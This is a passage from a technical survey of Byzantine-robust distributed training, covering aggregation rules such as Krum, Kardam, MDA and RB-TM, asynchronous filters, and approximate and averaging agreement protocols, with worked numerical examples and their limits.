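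For Krum, the radius in the proof is a multiple of the honest noise. With ten workers, the formula requires the gradient to be at least 4.8 times as long as the typical noise in a single honest gradient if one worker is Byzantine, and 9.1 times if three are. The mean of nine honest gradients has only a third of the noise of one, so the guarantee is far weaker than what averaging achieves without an attack. To halve the noise, workers need four times as much data per gradient. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that training reaches a region where the loss is "almost flat", and the size of that region depends on the noise.

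### Byzantine training as inexact optimisation

Optimisation researchers have studied gradients with errors for decades, mostly without attackers in mind. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, showed that much of this work applies directly to Byzantine workers. They start from (f, κ)-robustness, which limits the squared error to κ times the variance of the honest vectors. Suppose the variance is at most G² + B²‖g‖², where G and B measure how far the honest workers' gradients differ. Then

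‖e‖² ≤ κG² + κB²‖g‖²,

which is Ajalloeian and Stich's condition with ζ² = κG² and m = κB². The server can then treat the aggregation rule as a black box that returns a slightly wrong gradient.

It would be natural to expect this to lose something. The black box hides which worker sent which vector, and the server might have used that information to find the culprits. But for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least μ in every direction, ordinary gradient descent with a good aggregation rule ends at an excess loss of order

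(f/(n − 2f)) · G²/μ

when there are few enough Byzantine workers, and this matches a lower bound for all algorithms up to a constant factor. Gaucher and colleagues call the result somewhat surprising. It holds when honest workers send exact gradients of their own losses. If they send stochastic gradients, the server does need to track each worker over time to reach the best error, because a small bias can pass for noise in one round but not over many.

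The same approach applies to accelerated methods, which use information from earlier steps to take better ones. If L/μ = 100, the number of steps needed is proportional to 100 for gradient descent and to 10 for an accelerated method. But the proofs for gradient descent allow any m below 1, whereas Gaucher and colleagues' proof for their accelerated method requires m below about 0.1. Ignoring constant factors, and with honest workers as different as the theory allows, the tolerated share of Byzantine workers drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000.

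Their experiments trained a simple classifier on images of handwritten digits. With 40 honest workers and one Byzantine, the loss levelled off above its minimum, as the theory predicts. Gradient descent was much slower than the accelerated methods but tolerated more Byzantine workers. A third method did well on both speed and tolerance by having the server do extra work between rounds on its own approximate loss, which it gets from a small dataset or a trusted worker. This requires a source of trust that the basic setting lacks.

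### A flat point is not always a good model

All these guarantees concern the gradient, and a small gradient does not imply a low loss, because the gradient also vanishes at poor local minima and at local maxima. Allouah and colleagues define a resilient learning algorithm as one that finds a point where the gradient is nearly zero, because finding the global minimum of a non-convex loss, such as a neural network's, is NP-hard in general. Blanchard and colleagues consider it generally hopeless to prove convergence even to a local minimum, with or without Byzantine workers.

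Ordinary training has no better guarantee, but it usually works well in practice. This is less reassuring when there is an attacker, who may be able to steer training towards a bad minimum that it would be unlikely to reach through random noise.

Ajalloeian and Stich give an example where the guarantee is useless. Their loss is a smooth bowl between −1 and 1 and equals |θ| outside it, so the slope is 1 everywhere to the right of the bowl. If the error is always −2, the server uses a slope of −1 in that region, and θ moves away from the minimum forever. The theorem guarantees only that the gradient will be at most 2, which is true everywhere on this loss.

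To turn a small gradient into a low loss, one needs a further assumption. A common one is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition,

‖∇Q(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ(Q(θ) − Q*),

which says that the slope can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum. Ajalloeian and Stich prove that the excess loss then settles at no more than ζ²/(2μ(1 − m)) when there is no random noise. In the example with four workers, ζ = 0.25, μ = 1 and m = 0, so the limit is 0.03125, which is exactly the loss at θ = 0.25. If the bowl were a hundred times shallower, with Q(θ) = 0.005θ², the same error would stop training at θ = 25, with a loss of 3.125. An error of a given size therefore does the most damage on flat losses, where the honest gradient is weak. Strongly convex losses satisfy the condition, but nothing ensures that a neural network's loss does.

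### Late gradients and smoothness as a test of honesty

Smoothness also limits the harm from delays. In asynchronous training, the server updates the model as soon as any gradient arrives, so a slow worker may send the gradient of an older θ. Its error is at most L times the distance θ has moved since. In the example with exact gradients, θ goes from 10 to 7.29 in three steps. A worker three steps late sends 10 instead of 7.29, an error of 2.71, and the loss still falls. The inequality guarantees that the loss falls for delays of up to six steps. An honest late gradient is just another inexact gradient, whereas in asynchronous agreement the possibility of delay rules out any deterministic protocol.

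Byzantine workers are harder to handle in this setting, because the server receives one vector at a time and has no others from the same round to compare it with. Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018), in *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)*, proposed using smoothness itself as the test. Their method, Kardam, compares each new gradient with the last one that the server accepted and computes

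(change in the gradient) / (distance the model moved).

On an L-smooth loss, the change in the exact gradient between two parameter vectors, divided by the distance between them, is never above L. The server isn't given L, so it computes this ratio from each worker's successive gradients and rejects a new gradient whose ratio exceeds the (n − f)-th smallest of these.

Suppose θ has moved from 10 to 9 and the last accepted gradient was 10. An honest worker sends 9, so the gradient and θ have each changed by 1 and the ratio is 1. A Byzantine worker that sends −90, which is the true gradient times −10, gets a ratio of 100 and fails the test. But one that sends 10 again gets a ratio of 0 and passes, because the test only detects sudden changes in the gradient. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) applies a similar test to models received from servers. It found that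 a carefully constructed model can pass while being arbitrarily far from the correct ones, and added a second test for distance.

Kardam also has a second filter, which limits how often it accepts gradients from the same worker. Damaskinos and colleagues proved that no asynchronous method can tolerate even one Byzantine worker unless it limits delays or the number of gradients it accepts in a row from one worker. Without either limit, a fast Byzantine worker could supply every update. Kardam's frequency filter therefore ensures that at least f + 1 of any 2f + 1 consecutive accepted gradients come from honest workers. It rejects a gradient if any f workers would then account for more than f of the last 2f + 1. This forces all 2f + 1 gradients to come from different workers. With f = 3, a worker has to wait until the server has accepted gradients from six others before its next one can count,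 so a fast worker loses much of its advantage. Damaskinos and colleagues left open whether the filter is too harsh.

The gradients Kardam accepts provably satisfy a cone condition if n > 3f + 1. The proof assumes a smooth loss, honest gradients that are correct on average with limited noise, and a loss that slopes upwards far from the origin. As with Krum, the cone is useful only while the gradient is long compared with the noise. Kardam's smoothness test, called the Lipschitz filter, also provably rejects a share f/n of the gradients even when every worker is honest.

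In the Kardam paper's experiments, which used ten workers and f = 3 (just missing the theorem's condition), Kardam rejected 20% to 28% of gradients when there was no attack. When three workers sent the reversed gradient multiplied by ten, Kardam rejected all of their gradients. The paper does not report how many honest gradients were rejected in that test.

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, ran the same attack and also counted how many honest gradients Kardam rejected. Kardam again rejected every Byzantine gradient, but also nearly 99% of the honest ones, and the resulting model was worse than one trained on the server's small validation set alone. This was not a fair test of the theorem, because four or eight of the ten workers were Byzantine, more than the one third that Kardam is designed for.

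Yang and Li (2020), in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*, stayed within the limit, with three Byzantine workers out of 30. They trained an image classifier under the same attack and tried several values for the f that Kardam assumes:

| Assumed f | Honest gradients rejected by the frequency filter | Honest gradients rejected by the Lipschitz filter | All honest gradients rejected | All Byzantine gradients rejected |
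|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.15% | 40.97% | 51.12% | 51.08% |
| 8 | 28.28% | 28.26% | 56.53% | 56.44% |
| 14 | 85.13% | 3.94% | 89.07% | 89.08% |

Kardam did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart. Training did not converge for any assumed f, and on a language task it diverged. These results are stronger evidence against Kardam than those of Xie and colleagues, because the first two rows meet Kardam's condition on the number of workers.

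Noise is a plausible cause. The ratio divides the change in the gradient by the distance the model moved. Small steps make that distance tiny but don't reduce the noise in a stochastic gradient. Suppose θ moves from 0.10 to 0.09 and two honest workers send 0.6 and −0.41, each 0.5 away from the true gradient. The ratio is 101, although L = 1. The threshold also rises, because it is computed from equally noisy ratios, so whether a gradient passes depends mostly on chance.

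Later methods mostly test something other than smoothness. In Zeno++, the server uses its own small dataset to estimate whether a gradient would lower the loss, and rejects it if not. Training progressed even with eight Byzantine workers out of ten, but the server discarded about half of the honest gradients, and the method needs clean data at the server. Yang and Li instead restored the comparison between workers. Their server assigns workers to groups, averages the gradients that arrive from each group, and applies a robust rule such as the trimmed mean to these averages once every group has sent at least one gradient. Under the attack that defeated Kardam, this method still trained a reasonably accurate model.

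Dahan and Levy (2025), in *Weight for Robustness*, point out that the guarantees of all three methods leave an error that grows with the dimension and does not vanish as honest data accumulates, even without Byzantine workers. They require that less than half of the updates come from Byzantine workers, instead of limiting the number of such workers, because a fast worker has more influence than a slow one. Their aggregation rule weights each worker based on how many updates it has sent, and each worker averages its past gradients to reduce noise. Theirs was the first asynchronous Byzantine-resilient method to reach the optimal convergence rate for smooth convex losses, with no explicit dependence on the dimension.

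## Training without a trusted server

Without a trusted server, several nodes keep copies of the model and update them separately. A Byzantine node can then send different gradients to different nodes, as the traitor did in the three-general example, causing the copies to diverge.

Suppose three honest nodes compute the gradients 9.5, 10 and 10.5, and every node uses the median of the four values it holds. A Byzantine node sends 1,000 to one honest node and −1,000 to another. The node that receives 1,000 uses 10.25, and the other uses 9.75. With a step size of 0.1, their copies of the model are now 0.05 apart. If the gradient is the same everywhere, the attacker can widen the gap by 0.05 in every round, and after 1,000 rounds the copies are 50 apart. Yet neither node ever used a gradient that was wrong by more than 0.25. The nodes therefore need some form of agreement as well as a robust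 aggregation rule.

### Exact agreement on every gradient

The most direct solution is to keep the nodes' copies of the model identical. *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1986) describes how to do this for single numbers. The nodes take turns as commander to send their values, as the generals did with their opinions, and then all apply the same function to the resulting list. If the values are gradients and the function is a robust aggregation rule, every honest node makes the update a trusted server would have made, provided the machines round in the same way.

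A common tool for sending the gradients is reliable broadcast, which ensures that honest nodes never accept different messages from the same sender. Bracha's protocol does this in three steps:

1. The sender sends its vector to every node.
2. Each node forwards the first version it receives to all the others.
3. A node that has received the same version from more than (n + f)/2 nodes announces that it is ready to accept it. It makes the same announcement if f + 1 other nodes have done so. After 2f + 1 announcements, it accepts the version.

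Two versions cannot both pass the threshold in step 3, because more than f nodes would have to forward both, and at least one of them would be honest. According to *Amortized Asynchronous Byzantine Reliable Broadcast with Optimal Resilience* (2026), this was the first protocol to work in a fully asynchronous network with f < n/3. The protocol sends on the order of n² copies of the message.

Reliable broadcast is weaker than agreement because, if the sender is Byzantine, the honest nodes may never accept anything, and a node that is still waiting cannot tell whether a vector will arrive. *Asynchronous Agreement Part One* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2022) lists reliable broadcast among the weaker tasks that remain possible under the theorem of Fischer and colleagues. To get identical lists, the nodes must also agree, for each sender, on whether to include its vector. This is a one-bit Byzantine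 agreement, so the exact route needs either a synchronous network or a randomised protocol. In a synchronous network, deterministic nodes need three rounds for the broadcast and then, in the worst case, f + 1 rounds for the agreement. With ten nodes and f = 3, that is seven rounds per training step, compared with two when training with a trusted server.

The traffic is a bigger problem than the rounds. The table shows how much data ten nodes exchange in one training step, with four bytes per parameter:

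| | ResNet-50, an image classifier (23.5 million parameters) | A language model (1.6 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one gradient | 90 MB | 6.4 GB |
| Ten nodes send their gradients to one server | 0.9 GB | 64 GB |
| Every node sends its gradient to the nine others | 8.1 GB | 576 GB |
| Reliable broadcast of all ten gradients, n² copies each | 90 GB | 6.4 TB |

At 10 gigabits per second, each node would need about 7 seconds per training step to send its share of the broadcasts for ResNet-50, and more than 8 minutes for the language model. Training takes thousands of steps. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning*, reject state machine replication for this reason, since the vectors can take up hundreds of megabytes and the network is usually the bottleneck already.

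Their objection is weaker against newer broadcast protocols, many of which use erasure codes. The sender encodes its vector as n pieces, any n − 2f of which are enough to rebuild it, and the nodes forward pieces instead of whole vectors. With ten nodes and f = 3, each piece is a quarter of the vector, so the 90 GB falls to roughly 25 GB. That is still three times as much as sending every gradient to every node once, and the protocols still need the rounds and the one-bit agreements.

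### Approximate agreement on a number

The alternative is to let the copies differ slightly. Dolev and colleagues studied this for single numbers, with applications such as synchronising clocks and combining sensor readings in mind. In approximate agreement, every honest node starts with a real number and must eventually stop with an output such that:

- any two honest outputs are at most ε apart, for an ε chosen in advance;
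- every honest output lies between the smallest and the largest honest input.

In each round, every node sends its current number to all the others. It then discards the f largest and f smallest of the n numbers it holds, and averages the smallest remaining number and every f-th one after it. All the remaining numbers lie within the range of the honest nodes' numbers, because f Byzantine nodes can supply at most f numbers outside that range.

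Three honest nodes hold the numbers 0, 6 and 10, and a fourth node is Byzantine. The Byzantine node sends −100 to the node that holds 0, which discards −100 and 10 and moves to 3. It sends 100 to the node that holds 10, which discards 0 and 100 and moves to 8. It sends 6 to the remaining node, which stays at 6. The honest nodes now hold 3, 6 and 8, so the range of their numbers has shrunk from 10 to 5 despite the contradictory messages. After ten rounds, the range is below 0.01.

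Dolev and colleagues proved that each round at least halves the honest range if n > 3f. The lists of two honest nodes can differ only in the f entries from Byzantine nodes. Because each node selects only every f-th number, its i-th selected number can't exceed the other node's (i + 1)-th. The gaps between corresponding selected numbers therefore don't overlap, and their sum is at most the honest range. Each node selects at least two numbers, so the two averages differ by at most half that range.

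In an asynchronous network, a node can wait for only n − f numbers, and two honest nodes may receive theirs from different senders. Their lists can then differ in 2f entries instead of f. The same proof works if each node selects every 2f-th number, but then at least 2f + 1 numbers must remain after trimming, which requires n > 5f. Abraham, Amit and Dolev later reduced this requirement to n > 3f by using reliable broadcast in every round, which takes on the order of n³ messages per round. *Brief Announcement: Asynchronous Approximate Agreement with Quadratic Communication* (Mizrahi Erbes and Wattenhofer, 2025) reduces this to the order of n². No asynchronous protocol can work with n ≤ 3f, and Attiya, Flam and Welch note in *Brief Announcement: Communication Patterns for Optimal Resilience* (2025) that the same limit applies to reliable broadcast and several other relaxations of consensus.

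The theorem of Fischer and colleagues doesn't rule out approximate agreement, because its proof needs a sharp border between outcomes, where a single message delivery separates a state committed to 0 from one committed to 1. In approximate agreement, neighbouring states only need to have close outputs, so a chain of states can lead from an output of 0 to an output of 1 in small steps. The nodes also don't have to find out whether they have agreed yet. If they know a bound D on the range of the honest inputs, they can stop after log₂(D/ε) rounds.

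If the nodes don't know D, they can estimate it from a first exchange of values. Ghinea and Liu-Zhang point out in *SoK: Approximate Agreement* (2026) that in the original version of this step, Byzantine nodes can make the protocol run as long as they like by sending huge values. Abraham and colleagues fixed this by having the nodes also report what they received.

The number of halving rounds doesn't depend on f. Reducing a range by a factor of 1,000 takes ten rounds, whereas exact agreement takes 34 if f = 33 but only two if f = 1. In a synchronous network, approximate agreement therefore saves rounds only when many nodes may be Byzantine. It also doesn't let the network tolerate more Byzantine nodes. Ghinea and Liu-Zhang give the same limits as for exact agreement, n > 3f without signatures and n > 2f with them.

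### Why nearly equal models are enough

Whether nodes can train with slightly different copies of the model depends on whether the loss is smooth. If the loss is L-smooth, the gradients at two copies a distance D apart differ by at most LD. A node can then treat a gradient computed on another node's copy as an inexact gradient at its own, and the descent inequality still applies. For Q(θ) = θ²/2, copies at 9.9 and 10.1 have gradients of 9.9 and 10.1, which are equally useful. The loss |θ| is not smooth. Its slope is −1 at −0.001 and 1 at 0.001, so two honest nodes with nearly identical copies would move the model in opposite directions.

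Smoothness also limits how fast the copies separate. If each node follows the gradient at its own copy, one step multiplies the distance between two copies by at most 1 + ηL. With η = 0.1 and L = 1, the distance can grow by 10% per step, which could multiply a small difference by more than 100 in 50 steps. A round of approximate agreement on the parameters after each step halves the distance, so the step and the round together multiply it by at most 1.1 × ½ = 0.55. In the example of the straight slope, where the attacker adds 0.05 per step, this halving keeps the copies less than 0.05 apart forever.

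The distance must shrink during training because, near a minimum, an error of LD can be as large as the gradient.

### ByzSGD

El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues used these ideas in ByzSGD, a system with several copies of the server, in which some servers and some workers may be Byzantine. They argue that training in this setting "is easier than consensus". The servers don't have to apply the same updates in the same order, as long as the model ends up accurate.

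In each step, every worker collects models from the servers, takes their coordinate-wise median, computes a gradient at that median and sends it to all the servers. Each server combines the gradients by minimum-diameter averaging (MDA). If f workers and f servers are Byzantine, MDA takes the q vectors a server has received, picks the q − f with the smallest maximum pairwise distance, and averages them. The server then updates its own copy of the model without communicating with the other servers. The servers exchange models only every T steps (333 in the experiments), and each then replaces its model with the coordinate-wise median of those it receives. The system needs at least 3f + 1 workers and 3f + 2 servers because nodes never wait for all the others.

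The proof first shows that the servers' copies converge to one another. It measures their spread as the sum, over all coordinates, of the range of the honest values. Every server receives a majority of honest models, so each median lies within the honest range and the spread can't grow. But it may not shrink. Suppose there are five servers, one of them Byzantine, and the honest ones hold 0, 0, 1 and 1 in some coordinate. Each server uses four models, including its own. If a server that holds 0 receives the other honest 0, one honest 1 and a 0 from the Byzantine server, its median is 0. A server that holds 1 can likewise stay at 1 if the Byzantine server sends it a 1. If this pattern repeats in every round, the honest values never change. If the Byzantine server's messages arrive last instead, every honest server uses 0, 0, 1 and 1 and moves to 0.5.

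El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore assume that every pattern of deliveries among the honest servers has at least some fixed positive probability. In some of these patterns, most of the values each server receives for a given coordinate come from the same half of the honest range, and that range shrinks to at most three quarters of its previous width. The spread falls on average, and it tends to zero because the step size does.

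The theorem of Fischer and colleagues allows an adversary to control all delays, but ByzSGD's proof rules this out by assuming that delays are random. Under that assumption, consensus is also possible with probability 1. The analysis therefore doesn't show that training is easier than consensus, though it does describe a more efficient way to train.

The theorem concludes that the gradient at every honest server tends to zero, but it assumes that the gradient stays larger than a multiple of the noise plus a term proportional to d. These can't both hold throughout training. As with Krum, the proof supports only the weaker claim that training reaches a region whose size depends on the noise. The theorem also assumes that all workers draw their data from the same distribution.

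In tests on small colour images with up to 20 workers and six servers, ByzSGD lost about 5% in final accuracy when there was no attack. Its slowest version took around 32% longer than ordinary TensorFlow to reach 60% accuracy. The overhead in throughput (updates per second) was 24–176% in the synchronous version and 28–220% in the asynchronous one, depending on the model and settings. Training survived a Byzantine server that sent reversed, random or slightly rescaled models. Byzantine workers did more damage. When eight of them made small, coordinated changes to every coordinate, accuracy fell from 67% to about 40%.

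The synchronous version uses less traffic because each worker fetches and tests one server's model instead of collecting many. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* introduced this method, which requires a worker to fetch at most f + 1 models per step, and reports 70% more throughput than an earlier asynchronous system.

### The equivalence with averaging agreement

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) studied learning without servers in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*. Each of n nodes has its own data and its own copy of the model, and the adversary may delay any message for any finite time. They proved that learning in this setting is equivalent to a new kind of agreement, which they call averaging agreement.

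Suppose the honest nodes start with vectors x₁, …, x_h, with mean x̄ and greatest mutual distance D(x). A protocol achieves C-averaging agreement if, for any whole number N that the nodes choose, the honest outputs y₁, …, y_h satisfy

D(y) ≤ D(x)/2ᴺ and ‖ȳ − x̄‖ ≤ C · D(x).

The nodes can thus bring their vectors arbitrarily close together, but their mean may shift by up to C times the original spread. For randomised protocols, the conditions apply to the expected squares. If the honest inputs are 0, 6 and 10 and C = 0.3, the outputs may gather around any point within 3 of 5.33. Approximate agreement requires outputs to lie within the range of the honest inputs, but this definition doesn't. For vectors, the corresponding condition is convex validity, and the number of nodes it requires grows with d.

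The learning problem has a matching definition. Let Q̄ be the average of the honest nodes' losses, and let K be the greatest difference between two honest nodes' true gradients at the same θ. A method achieves C-collaborative learning if, for any δ > 0, the honest nodes end with models at most δ apart whose mean θ̄ satisfies

‖∇Q̄(θ̄)‖ ≤ (1 + δ) · C · K,

again with expected squares. The same constant C appears in both definitions. The error CK comes from the differences between honest nodes' data, and more training doesn't remove it.

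The algorithm that turns averaging agreement into learning is called LEARN. All nodes start from the same random θ, which they generate from a shared seed. In step t, each honest node does the following:

1. It computes a stochastic gradient at its own copy of the model, using more data per step as training goes on.
2. It runs averaging agreement on the gradients, with N = log₂ t rounded up, so that the spread of the results is at most 1/t of the spread of the gradients.
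3. It takes a gradient step with its own result, using the fixed step size η = δ/(12L).
4. It runs averaging agreement on the models, with N = 1, which at least halves their spread.

At the end, the nodes use the shared seed to pick one past step at random, and each outputs its copy from that step.

The proof follows the mean of the honest models. Step 3 introduces new differences between these models, but the differences shrink like 1/t and the halving in step 4 outweighs them, so the distance between honest models also falls roughly like 1/t. By smoothness, the gradients the nodes compute are then close to those at the mean model. Averaging agreement shifts the mean gradient by at most C times the spread of the gradients, and that spread approaches K as the noise and the distance between models shrink. The mean model therefore follows an inexact gradient whose error is about CK, and the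 descent inequality gives the stated bound. The number of steps needed grows like 1/δ³.

For the converse, suppose some method solves C-collaborative learning for all smooth losses, and let the nodes hold vectors x₁, …, x_h on which they want to agree. Each node j trains with the loss

Qⱼ(θ) = ½‖θ − xⱼ‖².

Its gradient is θ − xⱼ. At the same θ, the gradients of nodes j and k differ by exactly ‖xⱼ − xₖ‖, so K = D(x). The gradient of the average loss at θ̄ is θ̄ − x̄, so the learning guarantee becomes ‖θ̄ − x̄‖ ≤ (1 + δ) · C · D(x), which is the condition for averaging agreement. Choosing δ no larger than D(x)/2ᴺ brings the outputs close enough together. (The proof sets δ as if the nodes knew D(x).)

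The theorem implies that learning is easier than consensus, because averaging agreement is possible in an asynchronous network and deterministic consensus isn't. This holds even when an adversary controls the delays. But learning is no easier than averaging agreement, because any method that works for all smooth losses must also work for these quadratic ones. Every limit on averaging agreement is therefore also a limit on learning, whichever optimiser is used.

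The converse is trivial when all honest nodes have the same data distribution. Then K = 0, which corresponds to nodes that start with identical vectors and so already agree. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give a more efficient algorithm for this case. It skips the agreement on gradients, runs one agreement on the models per step with N = 1, and makes the gradient as small as desired.

### Two solutions and their limits

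One way to reach averaging agreement is to repeat MDA. In each round, every node sends its vector to the others, waits for q vectors and replaces its own with the MDA of what it received. Since at least q − f of the received vectors are honest, no two vectors in the subset that MDA picks are more than D(x) apart. Any Byzantine vector in the subset is therefore within D(x) of the honest vectors there, which limits the damage it can do.

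If each node waits for n − f vectors, the subsets that two honest nodes pick have an honest vector in common. Any two Byzantine vectors in them are then at most 2D(x) apart. Counting f Byzantine vectors and up to 2f honest ones that appear in only one subset, the distance between the two means is at most

(2f + 2f)/(n − 2f) · D(x).

The factor is below 1 exactly when n > 6f. With ten nodes and f = 1, the factor is ½, so each round halves the distance. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also showed that MDA can fail to converge when n ≤ 6f.

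MDA has to search through the subsets of the received vectors. With 100 nodes and f = 16, there are more than 10¹⁶ subsets. A node that trusts its own data can instead discard the f vectors farthest from its own and average the rest. This is fast and has nearly the same C when f is small compared with n, but it requires n > 7f.

The other solution, RB-TM, combines reliable broadcast with the trimmed mean and needs only n > 3f. Reliable broadcast stops a Byzantine node from sending different vectors to different nodes. Each node also reports which n − f vectors it accepted first, and waits until it has accepted every vector listed in n − f such reports. Any two honest nodes then have at least one honest node's report in common, and hence at least n − f vectors. Each node applies the coordinate-wise trimmed mean to its vectors, and the nodes repeat the process. Each round reduces the range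 of the honest nodes' values in each coordinate to at most f/(n − 2f) of its previous size. This fraction is 1/8 for ten nodes with f = 1, but 33/34 for 100 nodes with f = 33, so close to the limit the method may need more than 20 rounds to halve the range.

RB-TM's tolerance has a price in accuracy. In each coordinate, the result is within 2f/h of the honest range from the honest mean. But the extreme values in different coordinates can come from different nodes, and combining all the coordinates can give up to 2√h times the greatest distance between two honest vectors. The constant is therefore C = 4f/√h. The table compares the constants when every node waits for n − f vectors:

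| n | f | No protocol can have a C below | MDA | RB-TM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 1.33 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 13.3 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.86 | no guarantee | 45.4 |

We can infer little about the quality of the model from a guarantee that the mean moves by no more than 45 times the honest spread. RB-TM tolerates the largest possible number of Byzantine nodes, but its proven accuracy is poor in a large network with many of them. MDA is within a factor of about 1.5 of the best possible constant when Byzantine nodes are rare.

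The lower bound in the table, 2f/h, follows from what a node must do when it can't wait any longer. If it has heard from n − f nodes and all but f of them sent the same x, the f exceptions may be Byzantine and every honest node may have started with x, so the node must output x. In a network of ten nodes with f = 1, suppose seven honest nodes hold 0 and two hold 1. The Byzantine node acts as if it held 0, and the network delays the messages of one of the nodes that hold 1. The seven nodes with 0 each hear eight 0s and a single 1, so they must output 0. The other two honest nodes have to end up close to them, although the honest mean is 2/9. The same bound holds for asynchronous learning with a trusted server, since the server can't wait for the late messages either.

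If n ≤ 3f, the Byzantine nodes can dictate the result. With three nodes and f = 1, an honest node may receive messages only from itself and the Byzantine node. One of these two might be faulty, so a single message of z is enough to force an output of z. The Byzantine node can choose any z and send it to both honest nodes.

The ring argument for three nodes shows that, without signatures, n > 3f is necessary in a synchronous network too. The neighbours C₀ and A₁ in that ring have inputs 1 apart, so even N = 1 requires their outputs to be at most ½ apart. But each also has a neighbour with the same input, which forces their outputs to be 0 and 1. By the converse theorem, a general learning method also needs n > 3f under the same conditions. El-Mhamdi and colleagues state that in a synchronous network MDA needs only n > 4f and RB-TM only n > 2f. The RB-TM bound must therefore rely on signatures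 or on some other guarantee that a node can't send two different vectors.

### What the looser route costs

El-Mhamdi and colleagues compared their methods with plain averaging among ten nodes, with f = 1. On three ResNet models, MDA cut updates per second by a factor of at most 1.7 when all nodes had similar data, and the slowdown nearly tripled when the data differed. RB-TM was a little more than ten times slower than plain averaging with similar data, and about twice that with different data. Both methods had a larger relative slowdown on small models, because plain averaging of small vectors leaves much of the network idle. In a separate test with seven nodes, accuracy after each pass through the data was close to that of plain averaging. The experiments measured overhead, not resistance to attacks, and the code was not optimised.

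LEARN is slower when the nodes' data differ because the nodes must then also agree approximately on the gradients. At step 1,000, it has to reduce the spread of the gradients by a factor of 1,000. With ten nodes and f = 1, this takes ten rounds of MDA, and the models need one more. For ResNet-50, each round moves 8.1 GB, so one training step moves 89 GB, almost the same as the 90 GB that Bracha's protocol would use to broadcast all the gradients. In a synchronous network, exact agreement would take only five rounds instead of eleven. The advantage of approximate agreement in this case is that it works without any bound on delays. It saves a lot of traffic only when the nodes' data are similar enough to skip the agreement on gradients, or when the copies of the model are brought together as rarely as in ByzSGD.

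Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, examined whether other aggregation rules could replace the mean. They kept log t rounds of agreement in step t, as in LEARN, but aimed for the geometric median. The obvious way to adapt MDA is to take the geometric median of the chosen subset instead of its mean, but the resulting algorithm may never converge. So a rule that works well when a server runs it once can fail when nodes apply it repeatedly to different lists.

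Their own method does converge. In each coordinate, a node trims the received values to an interval that must lie within the honest range, and these intervals form a box. The node then draws a second box around the geometric medians of all subsets of n − f vectors, and moves to the centre of the two boxes' overlap. For a model with d parameters, the result is within a factor of 2√d of the best achievable approximation, or 2,000 for a million parameters. In tests with ten nodes, one of them Byzantine, the method reached over 78% accuracy in every setting, so it can do well even where the guarantee is weak, although one attacker among ten is a mild test.

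*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) returns to a single common result and computes it efficiently enough for very large networks. The nodes run Byzantine agreement only once, before training, to settle on a random seed. The seed assigns them to small committees, arranged in a tree, that are reused for every later step. To find the median of a coordinate, the nodes use binary search, counting how many values lie below a trial point and moving the point up or down after each count. For values between −1 and 1 and a precision of 0.001, this takes 11 counts. The committees add up the counts without revealing any node's value, and add noise for privacy.

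In GISKARD, the data each node sends grows only as a power of log n. In experiments with up to a million participants, the busiest node sent almost a thousand times less data than it did under the closest competing method. GISKARD assumes n > 4f, a synchronous network, and an attacker that chooses which nodes to corrupt before the protocol starts. An attacker that could choose later might take over an entire committee, because each committee has only on the order of log n members.

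## Why agreement on vectors gets harder with dimension

Byzantine agreement on a gradient, even one with millions of coordinates, needs only n > 3f if the nodes treat the gradient as an opaque string and only check whether two strings are equal. The required number of nodes grows with the dimension d only when the output must lie geometrically among the honest vectors.

### Long messages cost only bandwidth

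Nodes could agree on a string of L bits by running a one-bit protocol L times, but this is wasteful. A deterministic one-bit protocol needs on the order of n² messages when f is a fixed share of n, so L runs take on the order of n²L bits. Only about nL bits are unavoidable, because many nodes may have to receive a string they don't yet have. *Multivalued Consensus* (2026) summarises the classic argument for the n² bound, which Dolev and Reischuk made for the broadcast of one node's value. If some node normally received far fewer than f messages, an adversary could corrupt all of their senders, and the node would have to decide without receiving any.

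Protocols for long strings approach this minimum by deciding on a string separately from delivering it. The nodes first use short fingerprints or coded pieces to find out whether enough of them hold the same string, and they run one-bit agreement only on questions of this kind. The nodes that hold the string then send coded pieces of it to the rest, which can rebuild it even if some pieces are false. If the honest strings differ, all nodes may agree on a default value, which classical validity permits.

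*Fundamental Limits of Byzantine Agreement* (2020) describes the early progress. Fitzi and Hirt's 2006 protocol compares strings by their hashes and needs only about nL bits for very long strings. It has a small chance of error because two different strings can have the same hash. Liang and Vaidya removed the chance of error in *Error-Free Multi-Valued Consensus with Byzantine Failures* (2011), using on the order of nL + n⁴√L + n⁶ bits. *Improved Extension Protocols for Byzantine Broadcast and Agreement* (2020) reduced the terms beyond nL to n³, and *Multivalued Consensus* cites deterministic protocols that need only n² log n.

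For a ResNet-50 gradient, L is about 750 million bits. With 100 nodes, and ignoring constant factors, nL is 75 billion bits. The terms added to nL come to 3.7 trillion bits in the 2011 formula, a million bits if the added term is n³, and under 70,000 bits if it is n² log n. Similar protocols exist for asynchronous networks. *Optimal Adaptive Multi-Valued Byzantine Agreement* (2026) gives a randomised one that finishes in a constant expected number of rounds and in which L appears only in a term fL. All these protocols work with n > 3f, whatever the value of L.

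But they don't determine which vector to use. Honest nodes' gradients all differ, so a protocol that looks for matching strings may end with the default value. Broadcasting all n gradients avoids this, but the nodes then need a rule that combines them into a vector close to the honest ones.

### The safe area

Convex validity requires the output to lie in the convex hull of the honest inputs, which is the set of their weighted averages with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. For numbers, the hull is the range from the smallest to the largest. For three points in a plane it is a filled triangle, and for four points in space it is a solid tetrahedron.

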